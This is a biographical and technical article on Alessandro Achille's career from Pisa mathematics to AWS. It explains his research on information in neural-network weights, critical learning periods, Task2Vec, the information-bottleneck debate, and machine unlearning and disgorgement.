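# Alessandro Achille: career and research, from UCLA to Amazon Web Services

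## Education and career, from mathematics in Pisa to Amazon Web Services

Alessandro Achille is an Italian mathematician turned machine-learning researcher at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. As of March 2026 he was a Principal Applied Scientist for AWS Agentic AI, according to *Alessandro Achille*, his author page on the website of Strands Agents, AWS's toolkit for building AI agents. AWS Agentic AI works on such agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps, often using software tools. The page lists his subjects as autonomous coding agents, the foundations of machine learning, privacy, and the joint design of hardware and software.

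Achille has done most of his research with Stefano Soatto, who supervised his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and is now a vice president at AWS. In his papers, Achille argues that a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be used to measure what it has learned; that the influence of chosen data can be removed from a network after training; and that learning should make reasoning faster.

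Few independent sources cover Achille's life. The fullest account is Amazon Science's *I don't remember a time in my life when I wasn't interested*, a profile that Amazon published of its own employee. The praise in it comes from Soatto, who is Achille's former supervisor, his regular co-author and an Amazon executive. Much of the other biographical information comes from Achille's own web page. University and bibliographic records confirm the theses and papers, so there is little reason to doubt the outline of his career. Soatto's claim that Achille took his field to "the next level" can only be judged from the research.

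| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Master's thesis in mathematics at Pisa; first meeting with Soatto |
| 2016 | First paper with Soatto |
| 2017 | Internship on disentangled representations, almost certainly at DeepMind |
| 2018 | Theorem with Alessandro Berarducci; DeepMind paper |
| 2019 | PhD in computer science, UCLA |
| October 2019 | Lecture with Soatto under the joint affiliation "UCLA & AWS" |
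| About 2021 | Applied Scientist at AWS |
| 2023 | Senior Applied Scientist; finalist for the Mario Gerla Award |
| March 2026 | Principal Applied Scientist, AWS Agentic AI |

### Mathematics in Pisa

Achille's personal web page lists a master's degree in pure mathematics from the Scuola Normale Superiore, a highly selective school in Pisa, and the University of Pisa. He was also a visiting student in the mathematics department at the University of Leeds. He told Amazon Science that he was drawn to logic because he kept wondering why things in mathematics are the way they are.

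His supervisor was Alessandro Berarducci, a Pisa logician who lists model theory among his main interests in *Curriculum* (Berarducci, 2019). Model theory is the branch of logic that studies a mathematical structure through the sets that formulas can define inside it. In 2018, Achille and Berarducci published a theorem that gives conditions under which merging infinitely close points preserves such a set's dimension and its pattern of holes.

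In his master's thesis, *Groups definable in o-minimal and NIP settings*, Achille (2015) reworked the proof of a conjecture that the logician Anand Pillay had made in 2004. The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a circle. It covers groups that formulas can define in an "o-minimal" structure, where every definable set of points on a line consists of finitely many points and intervals. That condition rules out wildly scattered sets but allows number systems that contain infinitesimals, which are quantities above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

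Pillay conjectured that a compact group G of this kind, in a rich enough structure, has a smallest normal subgroup of a certain sort, written G⁰⁰. He also conjectured that treating elements of G as the same when they differ by a member of G⁰⁰ gives a compact Lie group (a smooth group built on the ordinary real numbers) of the same dimension as G. For example, if G is the group of rotations of a circle in a number system with infinitesimals, G⁰⁰ is the set of infinitely small rotations. Ignoring them gives the familiar circle, which has one dimension, as G does.

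Other mathematicians had already proved the conjecture, but their proofs relied heavily on algebraic topology, the study of shapes through algebra. Achille found this somewhat unsatisfactory for a result in model theory. He reworked the proof in a wider setting called NIP, in which no formula can pick out every subset of arbitrarily large finite sets, and removed as many prerequisites as he could. The thesis includes a relatively short proof of "compact domination", which lets one measure a definable part of G through its image in the Lie group, because the parts where the image is ambiguous have measure zero.

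The paper with Berarducci went back to topology and used it differently. Stephen Smale in 1957 and James Dugundji in 1969 had shown how to compare the holes in two spaces when a suitable map connects them. Achille and Berarducci applied similar techniques to a definable set X and the space X/E, which results from merging the points of X that a relation E counts as equivalent. Under suitable assumptions they obtained

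π_n^def(X) = π_n(X/E) and dim(X) = dim_ℝ(X/E),

where π_n is the n-th homotopy group, a record of the holes of a given dimension, and dim_ℝ is dimension in the ordinary real sense. If X is a compact definable group and X/E its quotient by G⁰⁰, the second equation is the claim about dimension in Pillay's conjecture. Their proof hardly uses the fact that G is a group, which is what makes it new.

Achille had left Italy by September 2017, when Berarducci presented their joint work in Padova. The talk, *On the dimension of bounded hyperdefinable sets* (Berarducci, 2017), listed Achille's location as "Los Angeles".

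### From table football to computer vision

Achille came to computer vision, the part of computer science that tries to get machines to interpret images, through a table-football tournament. Mathematicians and physicists at his school played each other for 24 hours every year, and the students used the event to show off their engineering. One year, after adding a live stream and automatic scorekeeping, they decided to track the ball in real time. Tracking a white ball on a green table was harder than they expected, and Achille took a class to learn how to do it. According to Amazon Science, that class eventually led to Soatto inviting him to do a PhD at UCLA.

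Soatto came to the Scuola Normale in 2015 to look for talent. He says Achille changed fields because his mathematics had become so abstract that he could see no way for it to affect the world. Achille has said that in Italian education it sometimes feels as though the more abstract you are, the better you are doing. The change was more gradual than Soatto's account suggests, since Achille was still working on model theory with Berarducci in 2017.

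Soatto had also changed direction more than once, as he told the Caltech engineering publication ENGenuity in its *Alumnus Profile*. He studied classics in Italy before turning to engineering at the University of Padova. During a year at Berkeley he got to know Hans Bremermann, who was modelling how HIV interacts with the immune system. A seminar then introduced him to the thesis work of Pietro Perona, a vision researcher, and he followed Perona to Caltech, where he earned a master's in 1993 and a PhD in 1996. He is now Vice President of Applied Science and Distinguished Scientist at AWS, and a professor of computer science at UCLA, where he is on leave but still advises students. At AWS he led the teams responsible for vision, speech and language services and for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks used in many current AI products.

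### UCLA and the question of generalisation

Achille's doctorate coincided with the rise of deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by a long series of simple calculations. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies them by its weights w₁, …, wₙ, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f:

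output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Engineers choose the number of layers and the function f, but training sets the weights, of which a large network has billions. The weights usually start at random values. At each step of training, an algorithm runs a few examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that is high when the answers are bad. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. After many steps, the weights hold what the network has learned from its data.

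A network generalises if it also does well on examples that were not in its training data. Training does not guarantee this, because a network with enough weights can memorise its training photographs, wrong labels included, and then fail on new ones. Large networks still often generalise well, and why they do was one of the main puzzles in deep learning theory when Achille started.

His approach drew on information theory, the mathematics of quantifying, storing and transmitting information. His first paper with Soatto appeared in 2016. He received his PhD in 2019 with the dissertation *Emergent Properties of Deep Neural Networks*, which uses the amount of information in a network's weights to bound its error on new data and to explain why networks develop useful properties that nobody designed into them. He had presented the theory at Caltech on 23 October 2018, while still at UCLA, in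 the seminar *Complexity, Noise, and Emergent Properties of Learning Deep Representations*.

### DeepMind and the first work for Amazon

During his PhD, Achille was a research intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Amazon Science describes a 2017 internship without naming the employer, but the project matches the paper he wrote with DeepMind researchers. He worked on a model that learned to represent a moving three-dimensional shape as it changed colour and orientation. A network's representation is the set of internal numbers into which it converts its input. The aim was to "disentangle" this representation, so that shape, size, colour and angle of rotation were each encoded separately. People can make sense of a blue banana without having seen one, because "blue" and "banana" are separate ideas, and a network with a disentangled representation should be able to do the same.

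Achille, Tom Eccles, Loïc Matthey and colleagues published the paper, *Life-Long Disentangled Representation Learning with Cross-Domain Latent Homologies*, in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. "Life-long" refers to learning from one collection of images after another without losing what the network learned from earlier ones. The "homologies" are correspondences between collections. When two collections vary in the same way, such as in the position of an object, the network should use the same internal variable for both.

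Achille enjoyed the project and thought it important, but the artificial setting bothered him. "I was not working backwards from a use case," he said. "Working backwards" is a stock phrase in Amazon's management culture, and his job there when he made the remark may have influenced it.

Achille interned at the AWS AI Lab shortly afterwards. AWS had a service that let customers train image-recognition models on their own pictures, and it needed a quick way to choose the best starting point for each customer from a hundred or more pre-trained networks. Achille treated this as a problem of measuring the distance between two learning tasks. Perona, Soatto's former supervisor, was among his co-authors on a 2019 paper from this work.

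He then joined AWS in or around 2019. In a lecture on 3 October, *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning*, Soatto and Achille (2019) listed their affiliations together as "UCLA & AWS", which is consistent with a move that year but does not show the month.

### Posts, Caltech and recognition

Achille is employed by Amazon, not Caltech, and worked at the AI lab that Amazon runs on the Caltech campus in Pasadena. He also describes himself as a visiting scholar at Caltech and lists a course there, CS103, on representation learning, information theory and control. He gives no dates for the position or the course.

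Achille was an applied scientist at Amazon when he last updated his web page, where the newest papers date from 2021. Amazon Science's profile lists him as a senior applied scientist. The profile is undated, but it places Soatto's 2015 trip to Pisa eight years in the past, so it probably dates from 2023. He was therefore promoted to principal scientist between 2023 and March 2026.

Also in 2023, the Italian Scientists and Scholars in North America Foundation (ISSNAF) chose him as a finalist for an award named after Mario Gerla, a late UCLA computer scientist. The biography in ISSNAF's *Mario Gerla Award* lists him as an "Applied Scientist", but it repeats his web page word for word, so it isn't evidence that his promotion to senior scientist came later.

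Achille's career is closely tied to Soatto's. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 37 conference papers up to March 2025, and Soatto co-authored 32 of them. The DeepMind paper is one of the five exceptions. Outside his conference papers, Achille has worked with other groups on less expected subjects, including a method for preparing the states of a quantum computer. His other regular collaborators include Aditya Golatkar, a fellow PhD student at UCLA with whom he began to study how to make networks forget data, and Luca Zancato, a co-author of papers on models with different kinds of memory. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist who holds a part-time position at Amazon, joined Achille and Soatto in 2023 for a paper on ways to remove improperly used data from AI models.

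## What a trained network retains from its data

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that a standard image-recognition network can memorise completely random labels. The same network does well on new photographs when it is trained with the right labels, so the number of weights can't determine whether a network overfits (does well on its training data and badly on anything else). Achille and Soatto proposed measuring the information in the weights instead, in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017). A network needs to store a roughly fixed amount of information to tell cats from dogs, however many photographs it has seen, but has to store more for every photograph if it memorises the labels.

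During his PhD, Achille held that a network generalises well when its weights keep little information about the training set beyond what the task needs. He later used the same measures of information in work on making networks forget chosen data, and later still argued for retaining more information in systems that reason.

### Counting the bits in a weight

The measure rests on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

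KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2 the answer is in bits, and with natural logarithms it is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, and someone records the tosses with a code designed for a fair coin. The code wastes KL(p‖q) ≈ 0.19 bits per toss. If the coin is fair and the code expects the biased one, the waste is 0.21 bits, so the order of p and q matters.

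It is less obvious how to apply this to a trained network, whose weights are fixed numbers. A computer may use 32 bits to store each one, but many of those bits may make no difference to the network's answers. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, ask how precisely one must specify the weights for the network to keep working. One first chooses a distribution P over the weights without looking at the data. After training on a dataset D, one chooses a second distribution Q, which is a cloud of noise around the trained weights, so as to minimise

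(average training loss under Q) + β · KL(Q‖P).

A wide cloud close to P makes the second term small, but it raises the loss if the network depends on exact values. The number β sets how much each bit counts relative to the loss. The information in the weights is the value of KL(Q‖P) for the best Q at that β. Q is only a device for measuring precision, so nobody has to add the noise to the real network. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp suggested in 1993 simplifying networks by minimising the information in their weights.

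For a single weight, let P be a bell curve with mean 0 and variance λ², and let Q be a bell curve with variance σ² around the trained value μ. Then, in nats,

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ln(λ²/σ²) + σ²/λ² + μ²/λ² − 1].

Suppose training narrows a weight's variance from 1 to 1/16. The first term is then ½ ln 16, or exactly 2 bits, because the standard deviation has shrunk from 1 to ¼ and it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick out one quarter of a range. The other terms bring the total to 1.32 bits if μ is 0 and 2.05 bits if μ is 1. Each further halving of the standard deviation adds about one more bit. A weight that can stay at mean 0 and variance 1 without raising the loss adds nothing, which is why weights that tolerate noise hold few bits.

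Trying out noise on millions of weights would be slow, but Fisher information gives an estimate. If one changes a weight by a small amount δ, the network's output probabilities move by a KL divergence of about ½Fδ², where F is the weight's Fisher information. One can compute F from the same kind of slopes that training uses. Balancing the two terms of the trade-off then gives the best amount of noise:

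σ² = β / (F + β/λ²).

(The 2019 paper has β/2 where this formula has β, because it leaves out the ½ in ½Fδ².) If F is zero, the weight has no effect on the output, σ² stays at λ², and the penalty for narrowing is zero. In the example above, the variance falls to 1/16 when F is 15β. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, F also approximates the curvature of the loss. Low Fisher information then means a "flat minimum", a region where the weights can move fairly far before the loss rises.

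### From few bits to good generalisation

A theorem by David McAllester, one of a family known as PAC-Bayes bounds, connects the KL term to performance on new data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and β = 1, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

test loss ≤ 2 × [training loss + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples and δ is now the accepted chance of failure. If a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly with 5,000 nats in its weights, the expected loss on new data is at most about 0.2. The guarantee runs one way only. Low information is enough for good generalisation, but a network with a high count may generalise well too.

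Achille and Soatto tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In their theory, memorising a random label among ten reduces the loss by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but adds the same amount of information to the weights, which carries a penalty of 2.30β. The network should therefore memorise random labels when β is below 1 and stop doing so above it. Three quite different kinds of network all switched abruptly from learning every random label to learning almost none, at values of β close to 1. When the researchers measured the information in the weights directly, they found about 3 nats more per image with fully random labels, reasonably near the predicted 2.30. With correct labels, the network learned the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1.

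They then compared their measure with the number of weights. As the network grew, its error on new images leveled off instead of rising. Changing the information through β produced the textbook curve, with high error at both extremes and the lowest error in between. This is the most direct evidence for Achille's position, though it comes from one kind of network on one small dataset.

The paper also links the information in a network's weights to what the network ignores. In another experiment, the researchers scattered ten small squares over images of handwritten digits. Networks with less information in their weights kept less information about the squares in their internal representation, but just as much about the digit, even though the training had not specified that the squares were irrelevant. The phrase "emergence of invariance" in the title refers to this effect.

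The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the trends. Achille and Soatto concede that their choice of P, which fixes the information only up to an arbitrary constant, makes their bound on test error vacuous. In the 2019 paper, Achille and colleagues built a toy model with 100 data points in which they could compute two measures of the information. The best possible measure, which averages over all the datasets the network might have seen, came to about 4 nats. The practical one, based on bell curves, came to between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, which is too large to give a useful bound.

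They argue that the two measures rise and fall together. Because stochastic gradient descent uses only a small batch of examples at each step, its steps are noisy, and the noise tends to push the weights out of sharp minima into flatter ones. In the toy model, smaller batches reduced both measures. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, smaller batches led to lower Fisher information after 30 passes through CIFAR-10, and so did training on fewer of the ten classes. However, neither ResNet-18 result compares Fisher information with accuracy on new images, and the mathematical link between the two measures depends on several approximations.

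### Critical learning periods

A kitten whose eye is covered early in life can permanently lose the use of that eye. Biologists usually explain such "critical periods" by chemical changes that make the ageing brain less adaptable. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for critical periods in artificial networks, which have no such chemistry.

The researchers shrank each 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which blurred it much as a cataract would. They trained networks on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs (passes through the training set), then on the sharp images for another 160. Every network saw as many sharp images as one trained without blur. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's error was permanently higher, by up to three times. In a second experiment, the blur lasted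 for 40 epochs but began at different points. It did the most damage when it began at around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late in training.

The kind of defect mattered too. Networks recovered fully from a period of upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network learned nothing from noise but learned from blurred images that images have no fine detail. The effect appeared in several types of network and with different training methods, and it was stronger in deeper networks.

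Achille and colleagues found a possible explanation in Fisher information. In networks trained normally, it rose steeply at first and then fell, even while accuracy was still slowly improving, and the network was most vulnerable to blur around the peak. They interpret the fall as a kind of forgetting, in which the network discards detail it doesn't need and loses the ability to reorganise itself. Networks trained on blurred images until epoch 100 came to rely on their last layers, and their middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after training switched to sharp images.

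All of this evidence is correlational, and part of it fits the theory poorly. The early epochs largely determined how well a network would perform, long before it reached its final minimum. The researchers suggest that the flatness of that minimum may be a side effect of good generalisation rather than its cause.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies networks simple enough to analyse with equations. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a table of weights, so the whole network can compute only what a single layer could. One experiment used a network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes. When the researchers blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. The same block starting at epoch 750 made almost no difference. The combined output was the same either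 way, so the early block changed how the network divided the work between its pathways but not its accuracy.

A second experiment tested generalisation by having the network fill in a 100×100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries, after training on a table with a more complicated pattern. Long training on the first table made two- and three-layer networks worse at the second. A one-layer network was unaffected, but only because it could never fill in the gaps anyway. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the damage disappeared. Critical periods therefore seem to need more than one layer and a shortage of data, but they don't require the biochemical changes of ageing or the technical faults that can stall training in ordinary networks.

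*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the linear result to an artificial defect in one half of the network that the other half compensates for. This explanation fits the two-pathway experiment well, but it doesn't apply to the table-filling network, which has no second half to compensate.

### Task2Vec

Achille found a practical use for these measures in his internship project at AWS, which was to choose a pretrained image model for each customer without trying every model. In *Task2Vec*, Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019) describe each task by the Fisher information it produces in one fixed "probe" network. They run the task's images through the probe, retrain only its final layer on the task's labels, and compute the Fisher information of the remaining weights. They then average these values within each filter (a group of weights that detects one visual pattern)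 to get a list of numbers that shows which patterns matter for the task. The list has the same length for every task, so they can measure the distance between any two tasks.

The researchers computed these lists for 1,460 tasks, such as telling rodent species apart or recognising denim, and prepared 156 pretrained models. The table shows the relative increase in error over the best available model for each task. The best models averaged 31.24% error on the species tasks and 22.90% on a mixed set that included clothing.

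| Way of choosing a model | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +59.52% | +112.49% |
| Always the same general-purpose model | +30.18% | +75.73% |
| Task2Vec, nearest task | +42.54% | +40.30% |
| Task2Vec, adjusted for complexity | +9.97% | +29.23% |
| Model2Vec, which also learns from past results | +6.81% | +27.81% |

Choosing the model trained on the most similar task worked less well for identifying species than always using a general-purpose model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection. The most similar task is often too simple for a model to learn much from it. The successful version combines the distance between tasks, measured using Fisher information, with a preference for models trained on complex tasks, whose strength was tuned by experiment. The tests used public image collections, so they don't show how well the method served AWS's customers.

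### The dispute over compression

Achille and Soatto's trade-off is a version of the "information bottleneck", which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999 as a way to keep only the relevant part of a signal. Tishby and others later applied it to a network's activations, the numbers that its layers produce for a particular input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that during training the activations first gain information about both the input and the right answer, then lose information about the input in a longer compression phase. They proposed this compression as an explanation for why deep networks generalise.

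Saxe, Bansal, Dapello and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that this doesn't hold in general. They reproduced the compression phase in a network whose units use tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The phase disappeared with ReLU, the more common function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They traced the difference to how the information was measured. The activations are an exact function of the input, so the information they share with it is in general infinite, and researchers get a finite figure by sorting the activations into bins. As weights grow during training, tanh outputs collect in the two end bins and the measured information falls towards 1 bit, while ReLU outputs keep spreading out.

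Compression also did not consistently accompany generalisation, since some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed but still overfitted. Compression still appeared when the researchers removed all randomness from the training steps, although Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had thought this randomness caused it. Networks did compress inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but they did so while learning the task rather than in a later phase.

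These results do not refute the claim about weights. Saxe and colleagues write that approaches based on weights "may sidestep this issue", and they cite Achille and Soatto. Information in the weights concerns the training set, not the current input, and it stays finite because its definition includes noise. The measure is still partly arbitrary, because the choice of P and Q affects the result much as the choice of bins does. It can change the result from 4 to 4,000 nats.

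The criticism weakens a secondary claim more. Achille and Soatto had written that compression of the activations follows from low information in the weights, and that this could explain what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw. The 2019 paper makes a more careful claim about only "effective" information, the part that would survive noise in the weights. Achille and colleagues accept there that the activations may hold enough detail to reconstruct the original image.

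Later tests of compression in activations have had mixed results. With better estimates, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that compression doesn't require functions like tanh, but that only compression in the last layer correlated with generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in standard image networks, even with tanh. The argument was heated at times, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a public reply to Saxe's group: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

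The question is still open. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) confirms that ReLU networks can generalise without a compression phase. It then redefines the bottleneck using the extra predictive power that inputs have when taken together, and compression reappears under this definition. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still lists the unclear causal link between compression and generalisation among the main problems of information bottleneck theory. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), however, cites evidence of compression in some ReLU networks and in VGG16, a larger image model.

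Some researchers now count the dimensions that the activations occupy, which avoids the problem of infinite information. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work of this kind and describes a robust decrease in dimension from layer to layer in both vision and language models. This supports the general idea of compression, but it differs from the compression late in training that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

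All these studies examine activations, so they neither confirm nor refute Achille's claim about weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) comes closer to addressing that claim because it uses description length, the idea behind both Hinton and van Camp's proposal and Achille's measure.

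## Removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model

A company that has trained a network on someone's photographs can delete the files, but the weights still hold what the network learned from them. Training a new network without the photographs solves the problem, but is slow and expensive for a large model. Achille and Aditya Golatkar began looking for a cheaper way at UCLA. They called the problem selective forgetting, though many others call it machine unlearning. The problem follows from Achille's earlier work because, as he told Amazon Science, solving it requires finding where the weights hold information and how to measure that information.

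### Hiding an answer and removing the information

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, imagine that the digit 9 asks a handwriting-recognition system to forget it. The operator deletes the output for 9, so every picture of a 9 now gets a random answer between 0 and 8. This hides the 9s, but the remaining weights may still contain everything the network learned about them. (The title alludes to a film in which a company called Lacuna erases people's memories.)

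The paper defines forgetting by comparison with a network that never saw the data. Let D be the training set, D_f the part to forget and D_r the part to retain. A scrubbing procedure S changes the trained weights w. An attacker who has the new weights can compute some function f of them, such as the network's confidence about a particular photograph. Forgetting is complete for that f if

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0,

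where P describes how the result varies over repeated training runs and S₀ is a reference procedure that does not depend on D_f. The attacker then can't tell better than chance whether the network ever saw D_f. A network that meets this standard may still do well on the forgotten data, since a network that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will usually recognise the cat.

No function of the weights can extract information that the weights lack. The KL divergence between the two distributions of weights therefore limits what any attacker can learn, whatever f is. Computing it directly would take a huge number of training runs, but Golatkar and colleagues prove that one may instead compare runs that share a random seed and average the results. If scrubbing shifts a weight from w to h(w) and then adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, the limit for that weight is

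KL ≤ ½ · average of [(h(w) − w′)² / σ²],

where w′ is the value that the same run would have produced without D_f.

Suppose a weight is 1.30 with the data and 1.10 without them. Without shifting the weight, adding noise with σ = 0.1 leaves ½ × (0.20/0.1)² = 2 nats, and σ = 0.2 leaves 0.5 nats. The extra noise reduces accuracy. If the loss on the retained data curves upwards around the weight with curvature B, noise raises it by ½Bσ² on average, so doubling σ quadruples the increase. Shifting the weight first sacrifices much less accuracy. If a calculation can move it from 1.30 to 1.12, noise with σ = 0.1 leaves only 0.02 nats.

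The full scrubbing step combines the two:

S(w) = w − B⁻¹∇L_r(w) + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) B^(−1/4) ε.

L_r is the loss on the retained data and ∇L_r is its gradient. The first correction is a step of Newton's method, which reaches the minimum exactly if the loss is quadratic. The last term adds noise to mask that step's error, which has typical size σ_h. In this term, λ sets how much forgetting counts relative to accuracy, and ε is random noise with variance 1. A weight with 16 times the curvature gets half as much noise. Because Fisher information approximates the curvature, most of the noise goes to weights that barely affect the loss on the retained data.

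In deep networks, the shift did not work. The full Fisher information matrix is too large to store, and the usual shortcut of keeping one number per weight was too crude for a Newton step. The shortcut was good enough for choosing the noise, so the researchers dropped the shift and only added noise. They assumed that the networks trained with and without the data were already close, because both started from the same pretrained weights. The table shows average results for forgetting 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class.

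| Error rate | Original network | Retrained without the images | Class output hidden | Fisher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten images | 0.0% | 19.3% | 100.0% | 23.3% |
| Retained images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| New images | 14.4% | 14.6% | 21.0% | 19.8% |

Adding Fisher noise brought the network's error on the images to be forgotten close to that of the retrained network, but raised its error on new images by about five percentage points. On a set of celebrity faces, the network forgot too little, with 8.0% error on the images to be forgotten, compared with 15.3% for the retrained network.

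Simpler methods could look successful when they weren't. Giving a whole class random labels, or training the network to misclassify it, produced error rates close to a retrained network's. But both networks then relearned the class very quickly, which suggests that the information was still in their weights. Random labels also made the network's predictions on the forgotten images unnaturally uncertain, so those images were easier to spot. The paper calls this the "Streisand effect", a term for how trying to suppress something can draw attention to it.

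The guarantee is weak for deep networks. In a small two-dimensional problem, scrubbing left less than 1 nat of information about the removed data. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the upper bound was about 33,400 nats, or some 480 bits per image, while a label among ten classes takes only 3.3 bits. The true amount may be far lower. To calculate the bound, the researchers also had to train a second network without the images, which scrubbing is supposed to make unnecessary.

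### What an attacker can learn from queries

Most people who use a commercial model never see its weights, only the outputs it returns for their inputs. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) calculate how much such a user could learn about the forgotten data from a given set of queries.

The limit for an attacker who sees only the model's outputs can be much lower than the limit for one who has the weights, because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Suppose an output depends only on the sum of two weights, which are 1.30 and 0.70 with the data and 1.10 and 0.90 without them. With σ = 0.1 for each, the limit for an attacker who has the weights is 4 nats. Both pairs add up to 2, so an attacker who sees only the output learns nothing. In the paper's experiments, too, the limit for one query was far below the limit for the weights at the same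 accuracy. Queries with images from the forgotten set leaked more than queries with unrelated images. The paper leaves open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could eventually work out all the weights.

The second paper also restored the shift. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, usually moves a network's weights only a little from their pretrained values, so the output can be treated as a linear function of that movement. With a squared-error loss, this gives a formula for the shift from the weights trained on all the data to those trained without D_f. In the linear approximation, the shift leaves the outputs on the retained images unchanged. The researchers then added Fisher-shaped noise as before.

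Golatkar and colleagues tested the method by removing 25 images from training sets of 500. Its errors and relearning time were closer than those from adding noise alone to those of a network retrained without the images. It also resisted an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set as well as the retrained network did. However, the calculation uses a square table with one row and one column for each pairing of a retained image and a class. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the table would hold 250 billion numbers, or about a terabyte. The researchers say the method was not ready for production.

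### Designing a network so that it can forget

By 2021 the work had moved to AWS, and the approach had changed. Instead of approximating how an ordinary network learns, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, train the linear approximation itself. They assume that some "core" data, such as a large public image collection, will never need forgetting. An ordinary network learns from the core data, and its weights then stay fixed. A second set of weights u learns from the users' data:

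output(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · u,

where f_c(x) is the core network's output for an image x and ∇f_c(x) lists how that output would change with each core weight. The model can still respond to images in complicated ways, but it is linear in u. With a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights, the loss is a true bowl with one lowest point, so the Newton step that failed in 2019 is now the right one. A short run of stochastic gradient descent finds it approximately, and a little noise covers the difference.

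The researchers tested the method with ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, on six datasets. The method was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. They then removed 10% of the training data in ten successive requests. Each request took two or three passes through the data, 16 to 25 times fewer than the 50 needed for retraining, and the results closely matched those of a network retrained from scratch. Deleting all the users' data is even easier and only requires setting u to zero.

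This is the best experimental result of the three papers, but it depends on the assumption about core data. The method can't remove anything from the core weights, so removing a photograph from the core data would still require retraining. The penalty that makes forgetting reliable can reduce accuracy. The paper acknowledges that removing information efficiently from an ordinary deep network "still remains an unsolved problem at large".

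Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues argued in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2023) that all three methods require heavy computation and constrain how a network is trained. The first two depend on stochastic gradient descent, and the third needs a special linear model. Their own method works however the network was trained. It teaches the network to imitate an untrained network on the data to forget, and the original trained network on a sample of the remaining data.

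The objection is fair, but the alternative doesn't guarantee any limit on what remains in the weights. It can also overshoot. After a ResNet-18 was made to forget pictures of rockets, the success rate of an attack that looks for training images fell from 0.98 to 0.00. The rate for a network retrained without rockets was 0.52. By the standard of *Eternal Sunshine*, such a large difference between the two networks is evidence that someone deleted data.

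### Model disgorgement

In 2023 Achille moved from studying individual algorithms to the options a company has after training a model on data it should not have used. His co-authors, all writing for AWS, were Soatto, Carson Klingenberg and Michael Kearns. Kearns, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book about building social values such as privacy and fairness into software. He had already worked with Achille, Golatkar and Soatto on a 2022 paper about privacy in computer vision.

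In *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), Achille, Kearns and colleagues define disgorgement as eliminating both improperly used data and its effects on a model. They sort the methods by when a developer must act and by whether the guarantee of removal is absolute or probabilistic.

| Method | When the developer acts | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | After a request | No influence | The full cost of training, and a new model that may disrupt software built on the old one |
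| Selective forgetting | After a request | Influence probably small | Estimates of influence that are unreliable in large networks |
| Compartmentalised training | Before training, then again on request | No influence | Lower accuracy and slower answers |
| Dataset emulation | Before training the final model | Final model never sees the original data | A large loss of accuracy at present |
| Differential privacy | During training | Influence of any one example small | Lower quality, and weak protection for groups |

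Dataset emulation uses one model to generate synthetic data that differ as much as possible from the original data, then trains a second model on the synthetic data alone. In the paper's test, a flower classifier trained this way was 52% accurate, compared with 96% for one trained on real pictures.

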